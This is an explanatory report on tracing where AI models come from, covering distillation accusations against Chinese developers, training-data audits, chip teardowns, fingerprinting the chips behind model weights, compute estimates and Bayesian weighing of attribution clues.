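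The dates in the agencies' entry for DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of teacher models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after the first release of R1. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of V3, so the agencies may have combined several models and dates. The accusation could still be true, but the list isn't reliable evidence of which teacher model's outputs were used to train which DeepSeek model.

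Moonshot's entry includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download and run privately. OpenAI's logs wouldn't record private use, so the agencies presumably had another source, such as a hosting company or material from inside Moonshot, but they didn't explain how they knew. They list models and skills for the companies but give no logs, account numbers or level of confidence for each pairing, so an outsider can't tell whether an entry came from an intercepted message or a published paper.

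We can't tell from the volume of text whether distillation is the core of anybody's strategy. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 15.1 trillion on which the K2 Team trained its largest model, but carefully chosen examples at the end of training can have a large effect. The agencies also object that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it obtained through distillation. Measuring how much of a model's ability came from its teacher would require training it again without the teacher's text.

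### Replies and the size of the effect

Few of the accused companies have answered the evidence in detail. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba hadn't replied to the state-run newspaper Global Times when it published its article on Anthropic's letter. That article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese company SenseTime. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is common throughout the industry. This is true, and Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate, but neither point explains the fraudulent accounts.

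Anthropic competes with these companies and argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. These interests are a reason to want an independent examination of its logs, but nobody outside the company has reported doing one.

In July talks with the US Commerce Department, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report. Reuters had reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, some of which name the teacher model. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples for training a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers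 described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. These disclosures are more direct evidence than any statistical test could give, but the teacher used in a research project may not be the one used for the company's flagship model.

Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. They may disagree because the official knows about traffic that the other two don't, or because those two know about engineering that American logs don't record.

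Small experiments show that the choice of teacher model can matter a lot. Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, which raised the Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 39.8% to 53.4%. Training on Llama 3.3's answers to the same questions raised it only to 42.6%. But five of their 24 student models didn't improve enough to keep, and a small model has much more to learn from a large one than Kimi K3 would from its American rivals. The result makes Washington's view plausible but doesn't show whether it is right.

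### Proving a recipe

A developer that wants to refute an accusation can let somebody repeat parts of its training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud set out a scheme of this kind in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). It is a more systematic version of the disclosure Upstage made when it showed its logs and checkpoints. In outline, it could work like this:

1. Before training, the developer fixes the data, their order, the code and the random seed, and publishes a cryptographic hash of each. The hashes reveal nothing but make later substitutions detectable.
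2. During training, it saves regular checkpoints and publishes their hashes too.
3. An auditor later chooses some stretches of the training and repeats each one from its first checkpoint. The result should be very close to the next checkpoint, though not identical, because chips round numbers differently.
4. The auditor also checks that each checkpoint predicts the text it has just seen unusually well. Models briefly overfit to recent examples, so text that the developer listed but never used should stand out.

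The auditor must also confirm that the first checkpoint came from the declared random seed and that the last one is the model the developer released. Otherwise the developer could supply an accurate record of a different model.

Storage alone makes this expensive. To resume training, the auditor needs the weights and the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight. Together, these commonly take about 12 bytes per weight. For a model the size of DeepSeek V3, one checkpoint would take about 8 terabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints would take about 8 petabytes.

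The smaller the deception an auditor wants to catch, the more of the training the auditor must repeat. Suppose the developer divides its training into 1,000 equal stretches and has falsified ten of them. An auditor who picks stretches at random must repeat about 260, or about a quarter of the original training, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false stretch. If only one stretch is false, repeating 50 gives a 5% chance of finding it. Random checks can therefore catch a developer that has lied about most of its data, but they will probably miss a short period of distillation. To catch that, it makes more sense to repeat all of the fine-tuning, where a teacher's answers are most likely to be and which usually takes far less computing than pretraining.

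Reinforcement learning is harder to audit because much of the training data consists of outputs the model generates during training. The developer would have to save those outputs and the scores they received. If another model gave the scores, the auditor could confirm that training with them produced the final weights and still not know which company's model it was.

The developer also has to reveal its data to somebody, and the data may include copyrighted books or private conversations that would lead to lawsuits. It could have an auditor inspect the data inside its own data centre and report only the verdict, but then everyone else has to trust the auditor.

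Even repeating the training perfectly proves only which text the model trained on, not who or what wrote it. A developer could label a chatbot's answers as the work of its own staff, and the repeated training would still match the original.

Marlin's fine-tuning used only 40,000 answers, so repeating it would take little compute, and an auditor could confirm within days that those answers turned the Seoul model into Marlin. To find out who wrote them, the auditor could ask the American company to search its logs for the same passages. Many long, exact matches would identify the teacher far more convincingly than Marlin's style, but the search might find none if the start-up had first used another model to reword the answers.

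## Establishing which chips trained the model

An auditor who repeated Marlin's fine-tuning would learn which answers went into the model, but not which chips the Seoul laboratory had used to pretrain the base model. An official enforcing export controls would want to know about the chips. Finding out who made a chip is much easier than finding out which chips trained a model, because analysts can cut a chip open.

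### Taking a chip apart

A teardown starts with the markings on the package, the casing around the silicon. They usually give a product name and date code, but a company can print whatever it likes there. Analysts may then X-ray the package to count the pieces of silicon, called dies, inside. Next they remove the casing, often with acid or by grinding, and photograph each die under a microscope. Designers usually write a part number into the die's metal layers, which is much harder to alter than the markings on the package. The photograph also shows the floorplan, the arrangement of processors and memory.

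The part number identifies the design, but several factories could have made the chip. To find the factory, analysts slice through the die and examine the cut edge under an electron microscope. They measure the spacing of the transistors and wires and compare it with that of chips from known factories. Yole Group's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro* lists CT scans, optical and electron microscopes and an X-ray test for chemical elements among the techniques used on one phone processor.

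Analysts need to compare many dimensions of a chip, because a single measurement can mislead them about how advanced its manufacturing process is. Notebookcheck reports on a teardown that found the finest wires of a Huawei processor were 32.5 nanometres apart, compared with 36 on an Intel chip. The Chinese factory's process was still behind the industry's best in other ways.

Huawei started selling the Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023 without saying how powerful its processor was. Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) reported that the Canadian firm TechInsights had taken one apart within about a week. TechInsights found a Kirin 9000s processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. TSMC in Taiwan had made the previous Kirin 9000 chips with a 5-nanometre process. According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC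 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials*, the new chip also had different markings and a different floorplan, so Huawei was not using up old stock.

Later teardowns corrected several rumours. PhoneArena's *Mystery solved as report tells us which chip powers Huawei's Mate 70* covers one about a phone, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) settles another. The most consequential rumour was about the Ascend 910B, a Huawei AI processor. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* notes that earlier reports had attributed it to SMIC.

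| Huawei chip | Earlier reports | What TechInsights found |
|---|---|---|
| Processor in the Mate 70 Pro+ | Kirin 9100, 6 nm | Kirin 9020, 7 nm |
| Kirin 9030 | 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved 7 nm process | SMIC's N+3, a shrunken version of its 7 nm process |
| Ascend 910B | Made by SMIC | A die made by TSMC |

Bloomberg (2024) reported the Ascend finding, citing people familiar with a teardown that TechInsights had not yet published. US rules restricted Huawei from buying such chips. *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024) reports that TSMC told the US authorities after TechInsights alerted it. TSMC also stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered matching chips. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, but TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cites industry sources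 who said Huawei had used such companies as proxies. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Sophgo on its Entity List.

It was unclear whether the supply had continued for the next model, the Ascend 910C. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had completed its first analyses, and Strom reported parts from TSMC and the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix in *TSMC, Samsung components still found in Huawei's Ascend 910C*. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent product. This is plausible, because Huawei had reportedly obtained enough dies for nearly three million Ascend chips.

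The teardowns established which factory made the die, and under China's wafer rule that would make the die Taiwanese. They could not show who had ordered it or how it reached Huawei, so investigators needed TSMC's order records to find out.

### Number formats, layer sizes and released code

The format of a model's weights can suggest what sort of chip the developer had in mind. Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits. Shorter formats save memory but lose precision, because a 16-bit format has 65,536 possible codes and a 4-bit format has only 16. Chips differ in which formats they can multiply directly. Nvidia's Hopper generation handles 8-bit numbers, and its successor, Blackwell, also handles 4-bit ones.

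DeepSeek released V4-Flash with its experts' weights in a 4-bit format called FP4 and most of its other weights in 8 bits. This isn't strong evidence that it trained the model on Blackwell chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its V4 models, describes adapting the weights to FP4 during post-training, after the pretraining that took most of the computing. The report adds that multiplying FP4 by 8-bit numbers has the same peak speed on existing hardware as using 8 bits for both, but could be a third more efficient on future chips. DeepSeek therefore had reasons to choose FP4 whichever chips it owned.

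The format doesn't restrict users to one manufacturer either. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the model on four AMD MI250 accelerators, which cannot multiply FP4 numbers directly. They produced up to 1,327 tokens a second for 64 simultaneous users with suitable software.

Layer sizes are even less specific. Chips multiply matrices in small blocks, so developers choose widths that divide evenly into blocks. DeepSeek V3's width of 7,168 is 56 × 128, which suits Nvidia's chips and most competing chips. A derived model also keeps its base model's dimensions, so Rakuten's model has the same width wherever Rakuten fine-tuned it.

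A model's design can also suit slow connections between chips. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, needs only one gigabyte per second of connection speed for every 6.1 trillion operations a chip performs each second. This may reflect DeepSeek's experience with the H800, a Hopper chip whose connections Nvidia slowed to satisfy US export rules. But a model designed for slow connections also trains well on fast ones.

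Released code mostly shows which chips customers can use. DeepSeek tested one component of V4 on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend, then published a version in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Neither the test nor the published code shows which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how other people have since trained the V4 models further on Ascend machines, so those versions, like Marlin, may have been trained on more than one type of chip.

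### Identifying the chip behind an answer

Chips round numbers after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by rounding to whole numbers. Adding 0.4 to 100.4 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Adding 0.5 then gives 101.5, which rounds to 102. But if a chip adds 0.4 and 0.5 first, it rounds 0.9 to 1, and the total of 101.4 rounds to 101. Real chips round much more finely, but a language model does so many calculations that the differences sometimes change a word in its output.

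The team used these differences to recognise the chip running a known model whose output probabilities they could see. From 256 requests, their classifier identified the right combination of chip, number format and software out of 18 possibilities 83.9% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. It could not distinguish two older Nvidia chips of nearly the same design. The team tested only whether the classifier could recognise the number format on language models it had not learned from. It was right between 22.7% and 60.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

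Wimbauer and colleagues needed only text. They ran three small models on 30 combinations of software and hardware, including three types of Nvidia chip, and looked for questions on which tiny differences changed the answer. When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, for example, the same model gave "Yes" a probability of 38% on one system and 56% on another.

With randomness switched off, the method identified the chip every time, using a carefully chosen set of 113 prompts. With randomness on, accuracy fell to 78% at the lowest setting and 58% at the highest, against 33% for guessing. The analyst must know the model and its system prompt and be able to run the model on every candidate system, which rules out the closed models of companies such as OpenAI. For Marlin, the method would identify the chips running the model, which the start-up might have rented last week, rather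 than the chips that trained it.

Rounding also affects training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* points out that two models trained on different types of chip can end up with different weights, even with the same data order and random seed. Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, traced part of the mismatch between manufacturers' chips to the order in which the chips add numbers, and found that the mismatch carries over into training.

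The training chips affect the finished weights, but an analyst who has only those weights cannot tell which differences the chips caused. An auditor with the data, the code and two neighbouring checkpoints could retrain from the first checkpoint on several types of chip and see which came closest to the second, but an outsider lacks nearly everything needed to do this.

### Traces of the starting weights

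No published method identifies the training chips directly from the finished weights. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published the closest method on 12 November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The method identifies the type of chip that generated a model's random starting weights.

The random numbers come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. To fill billions of weights quickly, a chip divides the work among threads, which run in parallel. Each thread has its own sequence, and the threads take turns filling positions in the file. In this simplified example, A1 is the first number from thread A and A2 is the second:

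| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 |

Both chips generate many of the same numbers, but from the fourth position on they put them in different places. The number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, gives the counts from the report, at 2,048 threads per core:

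| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100 SXM, H200 and H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell GB200 and GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes most weights, but a few stay almost exactly at their initial values, such as those for reserved tokens that never appear in the training text. The rest remain weakly related to their initial values. The researchers tried combinations of seeds and thread counts, kept the one that best matched these traces of the initial values, and checked it against weights they had left out of the search.

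Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations, so some would match fairly well by luck. It expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 standard deviations. The strongest results for the six models it linked to Blackwell chips ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

| Developer | Started on Hopper | Started on Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | V4-Flash, V4-Pro |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, K2.5 | Kimi K3, K3.1-Pro |
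| MiniMax | M2.7 | M3 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | Ling-3.1-flash |

Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro have the same seed, and K3.1-Pro may be Kimi K3 after more training, so these models could come from five separate starts. The researchers confirmed the matches for V4-Flash and Kimi K3 by generating the numbers on real Blackwell chips.

AMD's MI300X chip can produce the same arrangement if it is set to use 148 or 152 of its cores. For V4-Flash, the researchers found 377 values that Nvidia and AMD chips calculate slightly differently. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but it would be odd for a developer to limit the cores this way across a whole cluster, and the MI300X is restricted from export to China.

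The method's biggest limitation is that a developer could generate the starting weights on one machine and train on another, since generating them takes very little of the total computing. Developers normally have no reason to do this, because the training program can generate the weights on the chips it is about to use. In all 24 cases where a developer had disclosed its hardware, the method's result matched the disclosure. This supports inferring the training chips from the chips that generated the starting weights, but 24 successes are compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, and many of the models come from the same few developers.

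According to the report's summary, the trace supports the conclusion that Blackwell chips were used for training "without proving" it, but the list of findings goes further and describes the six models as "Blackwell-trained".

Now that the method is public, a developer can defeat it by generating the starting weights on an older chip. A future Hopper result will therefore be weaker evidence than a Blackwell one, since a Chinese company has reason to fake only the Hopper result. Derived models can also mislead, because they keep the trace of the original model. HUMAIN M3 should contain the same trace as MiniMax M3, whichever machines did the Arabic training, and Marlin's weights would point to the chips in Seoul.

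### Purchases, contracts and electricity

The remaining evidence comes from outside the model. A technical report can state which chips were used, how many there were and how many hours they ran. The developer's engineers are in the best position to know these details, but they may have reason to misreport them to satisfy their government, their suppliers or foreign regulators.

Purchase records connect chips to a buyer, who may not be the user. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports concern in Washington that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through overseas subsidiaries. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the US government alleged in July that Moonshot had both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. A rental contract shows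 who paid for which machines and when, but investigators would need the cloud company's logs to connect the machines with a particular model.

Chips can also move after an inspection. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reported on 30 November 2026 that Nvidia had announced it would make cloud providers outside the United States prove where their data-centre chips are. The requirement should make it harder to report chips in one country and use them in another, but it came too late for the models already in dispute.

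Satellite pictures and electricity records are most useful for very large sites. If each chip takes 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, a cluster of 2,048 would need about 4 megawatts, which it could easily draw inside a much larger data centre without anybody noticing. A photograph of the cooling equipment could show that a building has enough power for a claimed training run, but not whether the chips inside are Hopper, Blackwell or Ascend, or which model they are training.

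### Counting the operations

An analyst can check whether a claimed set of chips could have done the work at all. The first step uses the same rule of thumb as for HUMAIN M3, six operations per active weight per token. V4-Pro has 49 billion active weights, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

The next step converts this into chip-days, the number of chips multiplied by the days they run:

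chip-days = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, and Unemployment Labs assumes it is 35%. The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The peak speeds below are approximate and are for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Peak operations per second | Chip-days for V4-Pro | Days with 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
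| Nvidia H800 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 321,000 | 157 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 143,000 | 70 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 × 10¹⁵ | 401,000 | 196 |

Suppose DeepSeek had claimed to have pretrained V4-Pro on 256 H800s in 60 days, which is 15,360 chip-days. The job would take about 56,000 chip-days even if the chips ran at full speed throughout and used 8-bit numbers, which doubles that speed. So the claim would have to be false, or the figure for the model's size or amount of training data would have to be wrong.

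The calculation is much worse at identifying the type of chip. About 4,600 H800s could finish in the same 70 days as 2,048 B200s, and so could enough Ascend chips. An analyst could rule out the H800 only by knowing that the developer had too few or too little time. Utilisation is also uncertain, and at 20%, 2,048 H800s would need about 275 days instead of 157. The formula leaves out failed runs, experiments and everything after pretraining, so it tends to underestimate the total number of chips the developer needed.

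DeepSeek V3 provides a test. DeepSeek reported training its 37 billion active weights on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 109,000 chip-days on H800s running at 35% of their peak speed, or 53 days on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek disclosed. The company said pretraining took less than two months. The agreement is partly luck, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, so the chips must have been further below their peak speed than the calculation assumes. Many people doubted the disclosed number of chips when V3 came out, but the calculation does make it believable.

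Unemployment Labs estimates that DeepSeek needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months to train V4-Pro, though the number of chips could be anywhere from 750 to 6,000. At its figure of roughly $70,000 per chip, 2,000 to 2,500 chips would cost $140 million to $175 million. A purchase that large should leave invoices, even if the listed buyer is a shell company.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

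DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until the US tightened its rules in October 2023. In June 2025 a senior State Department official alleged that DeepSeek had large volumes of the faster H100 and had tried to get more through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

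Documents later supported the company's account. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about records the committee had obtained from Nvidia. The records showed that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia helped DeepSeek use H800s efficiently. Moolenaar was criticizing Nvidia, but the records are also good evidence that DeepSeek was using H800s.

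It doesn't exclude additional H100s, and neither can Unemployment Labs' method, because the H800, H100 SXM and H200 all have 132 cores. The public evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on Hopper chips is strong, but the claim that it used only H800s depends on trusting DeepSeek and Nvidia. The official's statement about H100s might be true even if DeepSeek didn't use any for V3.

The accusation about V4 is more serious, since the US has never allowed unlicensed exports of Blackwell chips to China. In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek had several thousand of them. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the report's unnamed sources said that somebody installed the chips in data centres in countries where they were legal, waited for the equipment companies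 to inspect them, then took them apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia called such reports far-fetched, according to Tom's Hardware.

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips, but declined to say how the government knew this. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported the official's remarks, and Reuters' *DeepSeek Used Nvidia's Blackwell Chips to Train AI Models Says US Official* (2026) reported that Nvidia declined to comment.

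For nearly nine months, the public case consisted of statements from unnamed people. The official and The Information's sources may have relied on the same intelligence, so their statements were not necessarily independent. The company's early work with Huawei on running V4 didn't contradict the statements, since a developer can train a model on one company's chips and run it on another's.

Unemployment Labs supplied the first public technical evidence. It is much better evidence than an official's word because anyone can download V4's weights and repeat the search, although an independent team should still do so. If DeepSeek did remove technical signs before the release, it missed this one. The case is strongest for V4-Flash, for which the researchers ruled out AMD and checked the match on real chips. It is reasonable to conclude that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips when it created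 V4-Flash, and that it probably trained both V4 models on them.

The smuggling story is much less certain. Tom's Hardware reports that smugglers and their customers prefer servers with eight chips, such as those built around B200s, because they are easier to move than the large racks that hold GB200s. The trace in V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, which is consistent with smuggling, but the trace in V4-Pro, the larger model, matches the GB200 or GB300. This is a slight reason to suspect that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro in a data centre outside China, perhaps a rented one. Smugglers could also have moved some racks, and nobody has published evidence placing either training run in Inner Mongolia or anywhere else.

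| Claim about DeepSeek | Public evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Trained V3 on Hopper chips | Disclosure, Nvidia's records, trace in the weights | Very well |
| Used only H800s for V3 | DeepSeek's and Nvidia's statements | Plausible |
| Created V4's starting weights on Blackwell | Trace in the weights | Very well for Flash, well for Pro |
| Trained V4 on Blackwell | The same trace, unnamed sources | Fairly well |
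| Trained V4 in Inner Mongolia | One unnamed official | Poorly |
| Used smuggled chips | Unnamed sources | Poorly |

The US Commerce Department can look for evidence that outsiders can't. Schwartz reported in July that its Bureau of Industry and Security is formally investigating whether Chinese companies, including Moonshot, have obtained advanced American chips. If investigators obtain serial numbers, rental contracts and job logs from Nvidia's customers, they could establish where the chips were and who was using them while DeepSeek was training V4.

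## Combining the clues into a stated probability

Few analysts can demand rental contracts or job logs, so most have only a handful of clues of very different quality, such as a matching token count, a familiar refusal and a test result with a rough error rate. From these they have to estimate how likely it is that a certain company built the model. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on how probable the claim was before any testing and on who else could have produced the same clues.

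### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects the odds before the evidence (prior) with the odds after it (posterior):

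posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a test catches 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones. Its likelihood ratio for a flagged model is 0.85 / 0.01 = 85. Here is what happens when an analyst runs it on 10,000 suspects:

| | Half the suspects are derived | One in a hundred is derived |
|---|---|---|
| Derived models | 5,000 | 100 |
| Derived models flagged | 4,250 | 85 |
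| Unrelated models flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98.8% | 46% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. In the second, the prior odds of 1 to 99 become 85 to 99, so a flagged model is still slightly more likely to be unrelated than derived. A company that scans every new release for copies of its own model probably faces odds like these. An analyst who tests one model because its configuration file already looked familiar is closer to the first column.

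The answer is also sensitive to the false-positive rate, and published trials often test too few models to estimate that rate precisely. If the true rate were 3% instead of 1%, only 22% of the flags in the second column would be right.

A p-value can't replace the likelihood ratio, because it accounts only for unrelated models. About 1% of unrelated pairs get a p-value of 0.01 or less, but the analyst also needs to know what share of related pairs do. If 85% do, the likelihood ratio is 85. If only 2% do because the test used too few prompts, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the result is nearly worthless, even though the p-value is the same.

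High p-values can also be misread. Qiu and colleagues propose using the p-value from their test as a "Non-Infringement Score". In their trial, it averaged more than 0.85 when none of the candidates was an ancestor of the suspect, and close to zero when at least one was. The gap is useful, but a score of 0.85 doesn't mean an 85% chance that the model is independent. An exact test would give unrelated models an average p-value of 0.5, so the higher average mainly shows that this test is conservative about flagging a model as derived. A court would need to know how often derived models score as high.

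### One suspect and hundreds of candidates

An analyst with no particular parent in mind may compare a suspect model with every open model available. With 300 candidates and a 1% false-positive rate, about three unrelated models will match by accident.

Suppose only one of the 300 candidates matches. If the true parent is certainly on the list, every candidate was equally likely beforehand and false alarms are independent, the matching model has a 65% chance of being the parent. If there was an even chance beforehand that the parent wasn't on the list, that probability falls to 20%. If the analyst had started with only this candidate and an even chance that it was the parent, the probability after the same match would have been 98.8%.

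DNA analysts have a similar problem when they search a database instead of testing a named suspect. SWGDAM (2018), a US working group on DNA analysis methods, excludes database searches from its recommendations on reporting likelihood ratios.

It helps to test any match on prompts that weren't used in the search, because a match that came from luck in the choice of prompts will usually disappear. New prompts won't remove a match that came from shared training data, so the second test also needs controls trained on similar data.

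### An invented stealth release

Suppose a model called Lantern Alpha appears online without a developer's name. Most people suspect Corvane, an invented company that has tested models anonymously before and is due to release a new one. An analyst gives Corvane a 50% chance, four other named companies a combined 30%, and any other developer 20%.

The analyst then finds that Lantern Alpha's token counts match Corvane's published vocabulary on 40 strings. Corvane might have changed its tokenizer for a new model, so the analyst puts the probability of this match at 0.6 if Corvane is the developer. Other companies could have adopted the vocabulary, so the analyst puts the probability of the match at 0.2 under each alternative.

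| Developer | Before | Probability of the clue | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvane | 50% | 0.6 | 0.30 | 75% |
| Four other named companies | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 15% |
| Somebody unnamed | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 10% |

The products add up to 0.40, and dividing each product by 0.40 gives the last column. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, which raises the odds of Corvane from even to 3 to 1.

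Suppose Lantern Alpha goes offline during the same hour as Corvane's own service. The analyst again puts the probability of this clue at 0.6 if Corvane trained the model and 0.2 if it did not, since other companies may rent from the same data centre. An outage has little to do with a vocabulary, so the analyst can reasonably treat the two clues as independent and multiply Corvane's odds by 3 again. Corvane rises to 90%, the four other companies together fall to 6% and the unnamed developer falls to 4%.

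### Clues that repeat each other

Suppose that instead of noticing an outage, the analyst tests another 200 strings and their token counts match too. The first 40 strings already established which vocabulary the model uses, so the next 200 will match no matter who built it. Because the new matches are equally probable under every hypothesis, the probability that Corvane built the model stays at 75%.

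Most pairs of clues fall in between. The analyst should estimate how probable the second clue is under each hypothesis, given that the first has turned up. If those estimates are 0.8 if Corvane trained the model and 0.6 if anyone else did, the second clue raises the probability that Corvane trained it from 75% to 80%.

The error grows quickly with the number of clues. Five independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have a combined ratio of 243 and raise Corvane's probability from 50% to 99.6%. If all five result from the same vocabulary, the probability should still be 75%. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, warns that wrongly treating observations as independent risks "double-counting" them.

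One way to check whether two clues are separate evidence is to ask whether an alternative explanation for the first would also explain the second. For example, if Trellis had trained other weights on DeepSeek's answers, that would explain both the refusals and the matching sentences of Agentaus 1. The two clues therefore shouldn't count as separate evidence that Trellis started from DeepSeek's weights.

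### The developer nobody named

The analyst gave 20% to an unnamed developer to allow for the open-set problem. If the analyst had instead divided all the probability among the five named companies in the same proportions, the first clue would have raised Corvane to 83% rather than 75%. People who guessed at Hunter Alpha's developer without allowing for a company like Xiaomi made this mistake.

The probability set aside for an unnamed developer can shrink too fast, even if it starts out generous. The example assumed that an unnamed developer was as unlikely to match Corvane's vocabulary as the four named companies were. But the unnamed developer might be a new laboratory whose founders brought their methods from Corvane. If the clue has a probability of 0.6 for the unnamed developer too, Corvane reaches only 62.5% and the unnamed developer rises to 25%. More clues of this kind can rule out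 the four named companies, but they can't separate Corvane from the unnamed developer. Corvane therefore can't get above 50 / (50 + 20), or about 71%, however many of these clues the analyst collects.

Nobody can test a model from an unknown company, so the analyst has to estimate these probabilities from other models. A sensible check is to count how many developers outside the list already use Corvane's vocabulary. The analyst could base the 20% on how often earlier stealth releases came from a company that hardly anyone had suggested. There have been few stealth releases, so the figure will be rough, but leaving the row out amounts to setting it at zero.

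### False claims of ownership

The calculation so far assumes that nobody has interfered with the evidence. Most fingerprinting research focuses on a thief trying to avoid detection, but an accuser may also be dishonest. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines accusers who claim independent models as their own.

In the schemes Liu and colleagues examined, an owner registers test inputs together with the answers that identify the model. If a suspect model later gives the same answers, a judge treats it as stolen. A dishonest owner can look for inputs to which independent models will also give those answers. Most of the published schemes don't mention a timestamp, but Liu and colleagues assumed that the judge requires one, which makes the attack harder. The timestamp would show that the owner registered the evidence before the suspect model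 existed, and so couldn't have tailored it to that model. The attack still works, because the evidence fits almost any model trained for the same task.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and tested several well-known ones, making successful false claims of theft under every scheme they tested. These included claims against the model behind Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. The judge can make false claims harder by requiring a closer match, but will then miss more stolen models.

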